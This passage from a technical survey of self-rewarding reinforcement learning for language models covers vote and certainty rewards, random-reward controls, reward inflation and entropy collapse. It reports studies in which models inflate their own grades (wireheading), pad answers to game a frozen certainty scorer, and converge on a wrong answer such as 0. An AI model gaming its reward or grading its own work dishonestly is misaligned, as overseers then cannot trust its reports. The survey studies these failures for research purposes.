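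In Wilson and colleagues' batch with 76 wrong majorities, the other questions made the vote-based update likely to help on most of those 76. Wilson and colleagues calculated how much each part of the update contributed to its cosine with the direction that would help on a given question. The question's own mislabelled gradient added 0.007 on average, and the other questions added 0.075. With reference answers, the other questions would have added about as much, 0.074.

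Wilson and colleagues also give a formula for how far wrong votes turn the update. Let $R$ be the size of the part of the update at right angles to the reference-answer update, divided by the size of the reference-answer update. Then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

The batch has $B$ questions, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have a wrong majority answer. For one question, the typical size of the error is $s_e$ and that of the reference-answer gradient is $s_g$. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors on different questions point the same way, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the reference-answer gradients. An alignment of zero means the directions on different questions are unrelated.

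Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 30% of a batch of 256 questions, with $s_e=s_g$ and $\rho_g=0.02$. The denominator is $1+255\times0.02=6.1$. If the errors are unrelated, $R^2=0.3/6.1$ and $R$ is about 0.22. If the errors have an alignment of 0.045, the numerator is multiplied by $1+75.8\times0.045\approx4.41$, so $R^2\approx0.3\times4.41/6.1$ and $R$ rises to about 0.47. If the votes deliver the full reference-answer component, the update turns by about 13 degrees with unrelated errors and 25 degrees with aligned errors. The table repeats the calculation for other batch sizes.

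| Questions in the batch | $R$, unrelated errors | $R$, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors, but with shared errors $R$ never falls below 0.45. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment below 0.0005 for errors from majority votes at the start of training. An alignment of 0.045 is close to what they measured when they deliberately flipped labels according to response length. Those errors also pointed against the reference-answer update, so $R$ alone understates the damage. With 20% of labels flipped this way, the cosine between the resulting update and the reference-answer update was only 0.29.

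The same test distinguishes rewards based on votes from rewards based on certainty. Intuitor's reward favors confident responses on every question, so its errors point in the same direction. After a correction for response length, the cosine similarity between its update and the update from reference answers was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models, but only 0.76 and 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models.

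All of this is consistent with the information inequality. A model can get a question wrong even when its responses to other questions show that it has the skill to answer it. Training on those other questions can strengthen the skill and change the wrong answer. The sceptic wrongly infers what training can do across many questions from what a vote can do on one.

The reply is limited because two training runs can diverge even if every update is similar. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once with votes and once with reference answers, and tested it on MATH500 after 20 steps. Single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with reference answers. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with reference answers.

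Votes therefore gave about nine-tenths of the gain that reference answers gave in single-response accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Single responses can improve through sharpening alone, whereas majority accuracy improves only when the most common answer changes from wrong to right on more questions than from right to wrong. This suggests that the votes mostly caused sharpening. They also corrected some answers, but reference answers corrected far more. The runs were short, and over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues checked, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

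### A proof about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem to offer the sceptic a more general answer. They prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated rounds of self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. Their reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to its own response, and their measure of a model's condition is

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

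where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's likeliest response in round $t$. This is the measure that Huang and colleagues used for the difficulty of sampling, recalculated in every round. It equals 1 when the model puts all its probability on one response to each question, and it grows as the model becomes less certain.

For a single round with $n$ training samples, Fu and colleagues show that in the worst case the failure rate is at least about

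$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose among. A model that starts out very uncertain may therefore fail however one designs the update. Over several rounds, the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

"Failure" here means that the model gives its most likely response a probability of one half or less, whether or not that response is correct. A model that always gives the same response to every question has $\kappa=1$, the best possible value.

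Repeated sharpening turns a small difference in probability into a large one, whether or not the more likely response is correct. At $\beta=1$, each full round of sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A response that starts 10% more likely than another is about 21 times as likely after five rounds, since $1.1^{32}\approx21$.

The proof also assumes that in every round the top response keeps some minimum probability and some minimum lead over the next one. These conditions apply to the course of training as well as to the starting model.

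Fu and colleagues present their result as an explanation of the scheme in which a model grades its own responses, but a written grade isn't a log-probability. In the experiments on Mistral-7B described earlier, rankings by written grades agreed with rankings from the model's probabilities only about half the time. The theorem supports the claim that repeated self-rewarding can make a model more confident, but it doesn't explain why models that graded themselves in writing gave better answers.

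### Random rewards as a control

Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't show that the reward supplied useful information. The natural control is a reward that supplies none. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. They compared several rewards by how many percentage points each added to accuracy on MATH500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH500 |
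|---|---|
| Match with the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Match with an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format | 13.8 |

The majority vote achieved 93% of the gain from reference answers, but random rewards, which carry no information about the answers, produced most of that gain. The vote added 5.7 points over random rewards, and the reference answers added 7.7. Subtracting the random-reward gain is crude because the effects may not simply add up, but it gives a better idea than the 93% figure of how much the labels themselves contributed.

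This also makes the result from He and colleagues less surprising, because a Qwen model that can improve with random rewards can also improve with 32 wrong majority answers.

In principle, random rewards shouldn't change the model in any consistent direction, because they raise each response's probability as often as they lower it. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping. With the usual limits, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling, and stops lowering it below 0.8 times that value. Updates can then only lower a probability that is above the upper limit, and only raise one that is below the lower limit. A token that starts at 90% can't reach 1.2 times its probability, so clipping can only bias its updates upward. Clipping can therefore strengthen habits the model already had, which for Qwen included reasoning in the style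 of computer code.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward signals, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model saw the test problems during pretraining (contamination). Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with random rewards, reversed rewards and rewards for matching a wrong majority answer.

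*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favors memorization as the explanation and looks for the network layers responsible. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but this rule would also count real learning as leakage.

The other rival explanation is the strength of the starting model. On this view, the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from, and some models outside the Qwen family also improve with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used data it describes as free of overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and found that clipped training on random rewards mainly changed the policy's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

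Some of the reported gains may also come from papers reporting scores for the original models that are too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

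The control weakens any claim that rests on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH500 alone, including much of the evidence for TTRL. It weakens results on other models less, because random rewards helped Llama and OLMo-2 models little or made them worse in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. In results collected by Wilson and colleagues, SRT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 52.7% to about 58.5% on MATH500, compared with 59.0% for reference answers. Intuitor raised an OLMo-2 model's average on GSM8K and MATH500 from 49.7% to 54.1%, compared with 54.2% for reference answers. These gains are much smaller than the well-known gains on Qwen, but they are harder to dismiss as gains that random rewards would also produce.

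In the gradient measurements, the update from a random reward showed no consistent agreement with the reference-answer update at any batch size, while the update from majority votes agreed with it on all five models, including two Llamas. A majority vote therefore carries a signal that a random reward lacks. But Wilson and colleagues measured these updates at a point where clipping has no effect, so their result can't show how much of the gain from a full training run comes from that signal. Their training runs used a Qwen model and didn't include a random-reward run for comparison.

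## Reward inflation, or higher self-given scores without better answers

Reward inflation is a rise in the self-generated reward while an outside measure of quality, such as accuracy against reference answers or ratings by people, stays flat or falls. Detecting it requires tracking both over the same training run. If both rise, the model is improving, at least on whatever the outside measure covers. The reward may not be the cause, since the experiments with random rewards showed that accuracy can rise for unrelated reasons.

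Reward inflation means that the gap between a model's scores for its own work and people's ratings of that work grows during training. A gap at a single moment is not enough to show inflation, because a model may already give itself 8 out of 10 before any training for work that people rate 6.

The outside measure should cover the responses that earned the reward as well as held-out questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight mathematics problems, using reference answers as the reward. After 55 updates, the model was within 1% of its highest reward and had gained 10.8 points on MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates to reach the same stage and gained 29.7 points. Rahman and colleagues argue that Llama mostly memorized the answers. Because the rewarded answers were correct, the problem was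 overfitting rather than reward inflation, though both can produce high reward with little progress on new questions.

A self-generated reward can rise in two ways, and simple algebra separates them. Let $r_0$ and $\pi_0$ be the scorer and the policy before training, and $r_1$ and $\pi_1$ the same two afterward. The change in average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_1]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_0]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_0]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_0]}_{\text{new responses, old scorer}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_1-r_0]}_{\text{same responses, new scorer}}$$

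A rise in self-given scores can be split into two parts. The first is how much higher the old scorer would rate the new responses than the old ones. The second is how much higher the new scorer rates the new responses than the old scorer would. Either part can grow even if the responses are no better.

### Over-optimizing a frozen reward model

With a frozen scorer, the second part is always zero, but the policy can still exploit the scorer's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy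 score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

They fitted formulas to the gold score in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. One formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other is for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

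The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. It returns to zero at twice that distance, where the selected responses are no better than ones picked at random.

Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early, but it did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

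Quality can improve even as the gap between proxy and gold scores grows. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score two points above average on the proxy will then, on average, score one point above average on gold, so half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise could never make the gold score fall, so something else must have caused the declines they saw.

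*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Reward inflation also includes runs in which quality merely stops improving, but it applies only to self-generated rewards. These rewards can change for the same response, so an easy check is to save some responses at the start and have the current model score them again later. If the same responses now get higher scores, the scorer has become more generous.

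### Full marks for answering zero

In Self-Rewarded Training, the model ended up boxing the answer 1 amid nonsense. Rahman and colleagues found a similar collapse, but the reasoning remained sound. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a majority-vote reward on 1,024 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. All 16 counted toward the vote, and the first eight were used to update the model. The training set included only questions that the starting model had answered correctly at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts.

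Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model answered 0 to every question. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, a response to a question about a sucrose solution multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole, got the correct answer of 68.4 grams, and then boxed 0 as its final answer. In another, the question asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque $\tau_0$ against a drag of $k$ times its speed. The response derived the correct answer, $\tau_0/k$, and again boxed 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1 because every other response to the same question also boxed 0.

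Almost all of that reward must have come from the change in the scorer. Suppose the starting model's majority answer had been 0 on 3% of the questions. A policy that always answers 0 would earn an average reward of 0.03 when scored against the starting model's votes and 1 when scored against its own.

The KL penalty gave little protection against this. Suppose that, after deriving 68.4, the original model would have boxed 0 only once in a million attempts. Boxing 0 every time then adds about 13.8 nats to the KL divergence, since $\log 10^6\approx13.8$. At the experiments' penalty strength of 0.001, this subtracts about 0.014 from a possible reward of 1. Replacing only the last few tokens adds less to the KL divergence than replacing the whole solution, which may be why the reasoning survived. Two printed examples aren't enough to tell how often the reasoning survived.

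The model could evidently still solve both problems, so its accuracy after the collapse understates its ability. This collapse therefore seems less destructive than the one on DAPO, although a benchmark that grades only the boxed answer would show much the same scores for both.

The collapse with 1,024 questions fits the finding by He and colleagues that training goes wrong on large sets but not on small ones. Results also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with majority voting on both mathematics and science without collapsing. In the same study, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward on science jumped sharply and its performance then fell, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics as its training reward rose.

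### When the model's grade is its reward

A written grade is easier to inflate than a vote because the model can just write a higher number, whereas a vote can be inflated only if the model's responses agree with one another. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested whether models learn to inflate their grades this way. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

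If the reward is the model's own grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, a grade of 1 earns the maximum whatever the quality of the answer. Honest grades for imperfect work earn some average $r<1$, so honest grading loses an average of $1-r$ in reward per answer. Africa and Ting prove that in their idealized setting, manipulating the grade remains the best choice even when future rewards also count. Like the proof about constant answers, this shows what an optimal policy would do, but not whether training will find it.

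The experiment compared three conditions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B trained on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. The table uses the paper's term "grade inflation" for the average grade minus the average outside score.

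| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score | – |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | about 0.92 |

The Honest and Selfgrade runs used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade set the reward, so using the grade as the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the gap. When Llama wrote summaries, the reward in the Selfgrade run quickly rose to about 0.95, while the ROUGE score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control run. Worse summaries, as well as higher grades, therefore widened the gap.

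The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret. Africa and Ting call it overconfidence, but a good summary may share few words with the reference, so a fair grade could be well above the ROUGE score. The reward in the "Honest" condition also did not depend on the grades, so it gave the model no incentive to grade honestly. In that condition, the gap was close to zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. In the Selfgrade runs, it was about 0.20 on film reviews, far less than on summaries.

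Models that inflated their grades did not always stop doing the task. Mistral-7B gave itself higher grades on arithmetic and still got 75% of the answers right. The runs were also very small, with 500 training rounds of one response each that updated only a small set of added weights. They show that grade inflation can appear quickly, but not how it would develop in a large model.

The original self-rewarding scheme was less exposed to grade inflation because DPO never trained the model on the grades it wrote. Africa and Ting trained on the answer and the grade together, so the reward could directly reinforce writing a high grade. They also compared each reward with a running average from recent rounds, so any grade above that average counted as progress.

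Comparing answers within a group, as GRPO does, would probably not have solved this by itself. If eight equally good summaries received grades from 0.6 to 0.9, those with 0.9 would get a positive advantage, and training would make that grade more common. Leaving the grade tokens out of the update would remove this incentive to give higher grades, although the model could still learn to write whatever it tends to grade highly.

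### Inflation without training

Scores can also inflate when the model's weights don't change. In an earlier study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored a college application essay out of ten and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. The study used 23 essays by real students and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long superseded.

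The human evaluation was an unusually good outside measure because three people rated each essay using the judge's rubric, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay. Pan and colleagues also used an offline judge, the same model reading one essay at a time without the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the scores from people, the judge inside the conversation and the offline judge started close together. The judge inside the conversation then scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and the human ratings fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ratings. On grammar and punctuation, scores from both people and the judge kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human ratings stopped rising after one revision or fell in the last few. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human ratings of its later essays rose.

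Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the offline judge was also the same model, and it did not overrate the same essays when it read them without the earlier conversation, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation. The shared conversation seems to have mattered more. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per setting, the study could have missed a moderate gap.

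The judge's weights stayed fixed throughout, but its standards changed with its input. Fixed weights are therefore not quite enough to keep a judge's scoring consistent. The judge must also receive the same kind of input each time, here one essay and the rubric, without the history of how the essay was written.

### Certainty as a direct loss

A model needs neither a lenient grade nor a unanimous vote to raise a certainty reward. It can become more certain of the text it already writes. How easily this happens depends on how training uses the score. The average self-certainty of a model's responses has a gradient with two terms:

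$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\text{SC}_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{SC}_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\text{SC}_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second term changes the scorer so that it gives the same response a higher score. Intuitor uses only the first term. If one instead trains on text the model has already written, with self-certainty as the loss, the update follows the second term.

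The second route can raise the score without changing the model's behavior. In the earlier example, four tokens had probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Squaring and rescaling these gives about 0.94 for the first token and 0.02 for each of the others. Self-certainty rises from 0.43 to 1.59, but the first token is still the most likely. If this happened at every step, a model that always takes the most likely token would write the same text as before. Self-certainty has no maximum, so the score could keep rising this way.

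Zhao and colleagues tried the direct loss as an alternative to Intuitor. Accuracy rose at first, but then the model collapsed, while Intuitor trained stably. To them, the early rise suggests that certainty is related to something useful. The rise could also have come from better formatting, which explains much of the early gain in other certainty experiments. They attribute Intuitor's stability to its use of self-certainty only as a relative weight. If every response to a question becomes more certain by the same amount, the advantages stay the same.

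That removes one source of inflation, but the policy can still learn to produce responses that score higher without being better. Reinforcing those responses also tends to make the model more certain overall. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, performance rose briefly and then fell, although a rate of $1\times10^{-6}$ was stable.

Rahman and colleagues used the same self-certainty reward in GRPO, and training collapsed in every setting they tested. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable on mathematics with majority voting, collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty, whereas Intuitor's main runs on small models lasted 58 steps. The data and batch sizes also differed between the two studies, but using certainty only as a relative weight may delay inflation more than it prevents it.

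### Why freezing the scorer helped once and failed once

If a changing scorer causes inflation, freezing it should help. Two experiments appear to disagree about whether it does. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Self-Rewarded Training, used majority votes from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B as permanent labels. Training was much more stable than when the votes were updated along the way, and accuracy was comparable.

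Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the base model to score the policy's responses for self-certainty, with 224 responses per update. Around the 100th update, the policy learned to add a second, already solved problem after its answer to the real one. Its responses suddenly became much longer, and validation accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current policy did the scoring instead.

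Freezing removed the second route to inflation in both cases, so the difference must come from how much new text can raise the score when the scoring is fixed. A stored label specifies one answer, and the reward depends only on whether the extracted answer matches it. Adding a solved problem to the response therefore gains nothing unless it changes the extracted answer to match the label. A model that boxes 0 every time earns reward only on questions whose label is 0.

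The limit can be made exact. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training questions with a wrong label. On a correctly labelled question, the reward is the same as correctness. On a wrongly labelled one, it can exceed correctness by at most 1. Averaged over the training questions,

$$\text{reward}-\text{accuracy}\le\varepsilon$$

Wilson and colleagues found that a vote from the same base model was right on 66.4% of MATH500. Training on those votes as fixed labels could therefore never raise the reward more than 33.6 points above accuracy on those questions, because the share of wrong labels, $\varepsilon$, could not grow. When the model votes again at every step, the reward still cannot exceed accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$, but training can now increase $\varepsilon$. In the all-zero collapse, $\varepsilon$ came close to 1.

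A fixed certainty scorer has no such limit. It averages over every token, so predictable filler can raise the score of an unchanged solution. If a solution has 300 tokens with an average self-certainty of 10, and the policy adds 600 tokens that average 20, the response's score rises to about 16.7. The frozen reward models of Gao and colleagues failed in a broadly similar way, since they also scored any text and the policy could keep searching for higher-scoring text.

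Other runs by Zhao and colleagues support this account. With the average log-probability per token as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B soon learned to write longer responses, and training became unstable. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. This tendency grew stronger under Intuitor's original settings, even though the scorer was the current policy. Changing the prompt and the training settings fixed it. Updating the scorer during training therefore does not always prevent this kind of padding.

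It is less clear why the moving scorer resisted padding on the smaller model. One possibility is that the current policy becomes more certain of its ordinary solutions as it trains, so filler helps less. A frozen copy's certainty about a given solution stays fixed, so the policy can score higher only by writing different text.

The distinction between a fixed label and a fixed scoring function is an inference, because neither paper compares the two kinds of frozen scorer and the experiments used different models and training algorithms. One could test this inference by keeping the frozen certainty scorer but averaging only over the tokens up to the first boxed answer. If the policy then stayed accurate well past the 100th update, padding probably caused the original run to collapse. If it collapsed anyway, the fixed scorer had some other weakness, such as overrating predictable but wrong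 solutions.

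## Entropy collapse, or the loss of variety in outputs

GRPO and similar methods train a model on the differences among its own responses, so the training signal weakens as training makes those responses more alike. Entropy collapse is the extreme case, in which token entropy or answer entropy has fallen so far that training can no longer find better responses. Entropy can fall with or without reward inflation.

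### Token entropy and answer entropy can move apart

Let $Y$ be a whole response to the question $x$, $A$ its final answer, and $H_t$ the token entropy at step $t$. One can add up the entropy of the response in two ways:

$$H(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]=H(A\mid x)+H(Y\mid A,x)$$

The first sum runs over tokens. The second separates the answer entropy, $H(A\mid x)$, from the variety among responses that share an answer. Answer entropy can therefore be zero while token entropy is high. Answers can also vary widely when token entropy is low, if the response is long. An average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, while the entropy of 16 equally common answers is only about 2.8 nats.

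Majority voting can make a model's answers less varied without reducing its token entropy. When Self-Rewarded Training collapsed on DAPO, the model boxed the answer 1 every time, but the text around it was close to random. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, saw a similar pattern in the training curves of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their reward was the share of the group that gave the same answer, plus a small bonus for boxing it. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 75.0% at step 60, then fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. The model converged on one dominant answer while token entropy and response length rose, so monitoring token entropy alone would have missed the loss of variety.

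GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so senseless text that ends in the popular answer gets as much credit as good reasoning. This explains why the reward doesn't stop the text from drifting, but not why the text becomes more random.

A certainty reward scores every token, so it directly reduces variety in the text. When Joarder and colleagues trained the same model on self-certainty alone, token entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats by step 60, and responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. Multiplying entropy by length gives a rough total of 2,400 nats per response before training and 8 after the collapse. Answer entropy can't exceed that total, and the answers became even less varied than this limit requires. By the end, the model gave no readable answer to any GSM8K problem.

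### How a group runs out of differences

With a certainty or agreement reward, collapse can develop as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of responses, which is its only way of discovering a better one.
2. The reward makes the high-scoring responses more likely. These are mostly responses the model already favored.
3. The next group varies less, and rare approaches appear in fewer groups.
4. Differences in reward within the group shrink. With a majority vote, they vanish once all the answers agree.
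5. A better response may still have some probability, but training can't reinforce it if the policy never samples it.

A response with probability $p$ appears at least once in a group of $N$ sampled responses with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. In a group of 16, a good approach with a probability of 5% appears 56% of the time. If training cuts its probability to 0.5%, it appears 8% of the time, and at 0.05% it appears less than 1% of the time. Switching to reference answers at that point helps little, because training can reward only the responses that the model samples.

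Certainty scores almost never tie, so the advantages don't vanish as they do with a vote, but the gradient still shrinks as the policy's token probabilities approach 1. If the policy samples token $v$, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its raw score is $1-p(v)$, which is 0.3 at a probability of 0.7 but only 0.001 at 0.999. Once nearly every token is that likely, even a large advantage barely changes the policy.

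Whether an update lowers entropy depends on which tokens it favors. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. Doubling the weight of the likely token and rescaling lowers the entropy to 0.66, while doing the same to one of the unlikely tokens raises it to 1.03. Training on reference answers sometimes raises entropy because a correct answer can come from an unlikely choice, whereas a certainty reward tends to lower it.

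Accuracy can rise for a while before the damage shows. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple model that outputs two tokens. The first token is B, C or W, and only C is correct. The model is more certain about the second token after C than after B, and most certain after W. Self-certainty training therefore moves probability from B toward C and W.

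| Stage | B | C (correct) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Highest accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Later | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

In the end the model almost always chooses W, and its expected self-certainty keeps rising while its accuracy falls. The same preference for certainty causes both the improvement and the failure. The example shows only that this can happen, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real models are far more complicated.

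### Falling entropy is not always a failure

A model that learns to answer correctly should become less varied, because it stops producing many kinds of wrong answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, from training on programming problems with real tests as the reward. With one pass over each batch of responses, entropy was 0.92 after about 100 steps and the model solved 15.4% of the benchmark. With three passes and a changed clipping setting, entropy was 0.66 and the model solved 17.7%.

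The level of entropy isn't a reliable guide either. In one of the runs by Lu and colleagues, the model was most accurate, at 73.4%, when its token entropy was about 0.10. In the self-certainty run by Joarder and colleagues, entropy had reached 0.08 by step 60, yet the model still scored 64.8% on GSM8K at step 80, and its accuracy collapsed much later. A steep fall in entropy can therefore be an early warning, but one has to check accuracy to know whether the model is converging on good responses or losing them.

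### What was left after long certainty training

Joarder and colleagues trained with Intuitor's reward for far longer than Zhao and colleagues had. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 72.9% at step 40, then dropped to 44.9% by step 140 and to zero by step 200. Token entropy stayed between 0.03 and 0.17 nats. The responses had become templates of about 100 tokens. In a typical one, the model wrote that it would take a "systematic approach", named the first quantity to find, repeated that step, and never worked anything out.

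These templates varied slightly with the input. For a problem about a man named Carl, the template correctly started with finding his weight. The model could still process the question, but it no longer produced the less predictable text in which it would have done the calculation.

Sampling more responses didn't recover the lost ability. On Qwen2.5-7B, Joarder and colleagues drew 8 responses to each GSM8K problem and 16 to each MATH500 problem. From step 120 onward, no response to any problem was correct, so there would have been nothing to reward even with an answer key.

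The loss depended on how the question was asked. After 340 steps, the 3-billion-parameter model scored zero on GSM8K but 28.0% on MMLU-Pro, down from a peak of 39.3%. The paper attributes the difference to MMLU-Pro's ten fixed options, which leave less room for answers to drift. The MMLU-Pro prompt also contained five worked examples and looked unlike the training prompts, so it may not have triggered the template. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 3.2% on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing.

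Lu and colleagues found the same divergence between certainty and accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and token entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028. Accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between steps 20 and 40 and entropy fell from 0.072 to 0.016.

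They blame the averaging of certainty over the whole response. A high average can hide uncertain passages, and certainty did vary more within responses as training went on. To see which tokens mattered, they ranked each response's tokens by certainty and rewarded only part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave quick gains and then a large decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth kept accuracy near 60% at the end. One possible reason is that self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it on tokens it was already certain of without improving the uncertain steps.

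Simpler changes to the reward didn't prevent collapse. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses in each group of eight, and 0 to the rest, raised peak accuracy to 75.9%, but final accuracy was 6.1%. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the responses left final accuracies of 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%. The collapse therefore wasn't due only to the reward being continuous or to each update using too many responses.

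Some failing responses were long. Late in training, an Intuitor response spent 3,641 tokens trying to find the proper divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 / 2 = 142, but left 142 off the list and repeatedly checked the incomplete list. An earlier checkpoint had solved the same problem in 2,691 tokens with lower self-certainty. The damage also varied between runs. Another Intuitor run in the same paper peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%.

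### Certainty rewards for writing code

Jin and colleagues tested whether certainty rewards work for programming, where good tests are expensive and equivalent programs can look very different. Two of them, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on Intuitor. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples. They trained it on 6,753 competitive programming problems. At each step, it wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems.

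They compared rewards from real tests with four certainty rewards: self-certainty, negative token entropy, the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. On LiveCodeBench, the token-entropy reward reached 16.6% by step 30, and the log-probability reward reached 15.1% by step 50. Training on real tests reached 15.4% by step 100. Self-certainty peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200.

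Some of the improvement in the early results may have come from shorter responses rather than a useful reward signal. Responses initially averaged about 7,300 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so many were probably cut off. In a second set of runs with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model scored 15.2% after training on random rewards and no more than 14.5% with any certainty reward, so the certainty scores did not clearly help this model.

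By step 100, the certainty runs differed greatly from the run with real tests.

| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Real tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
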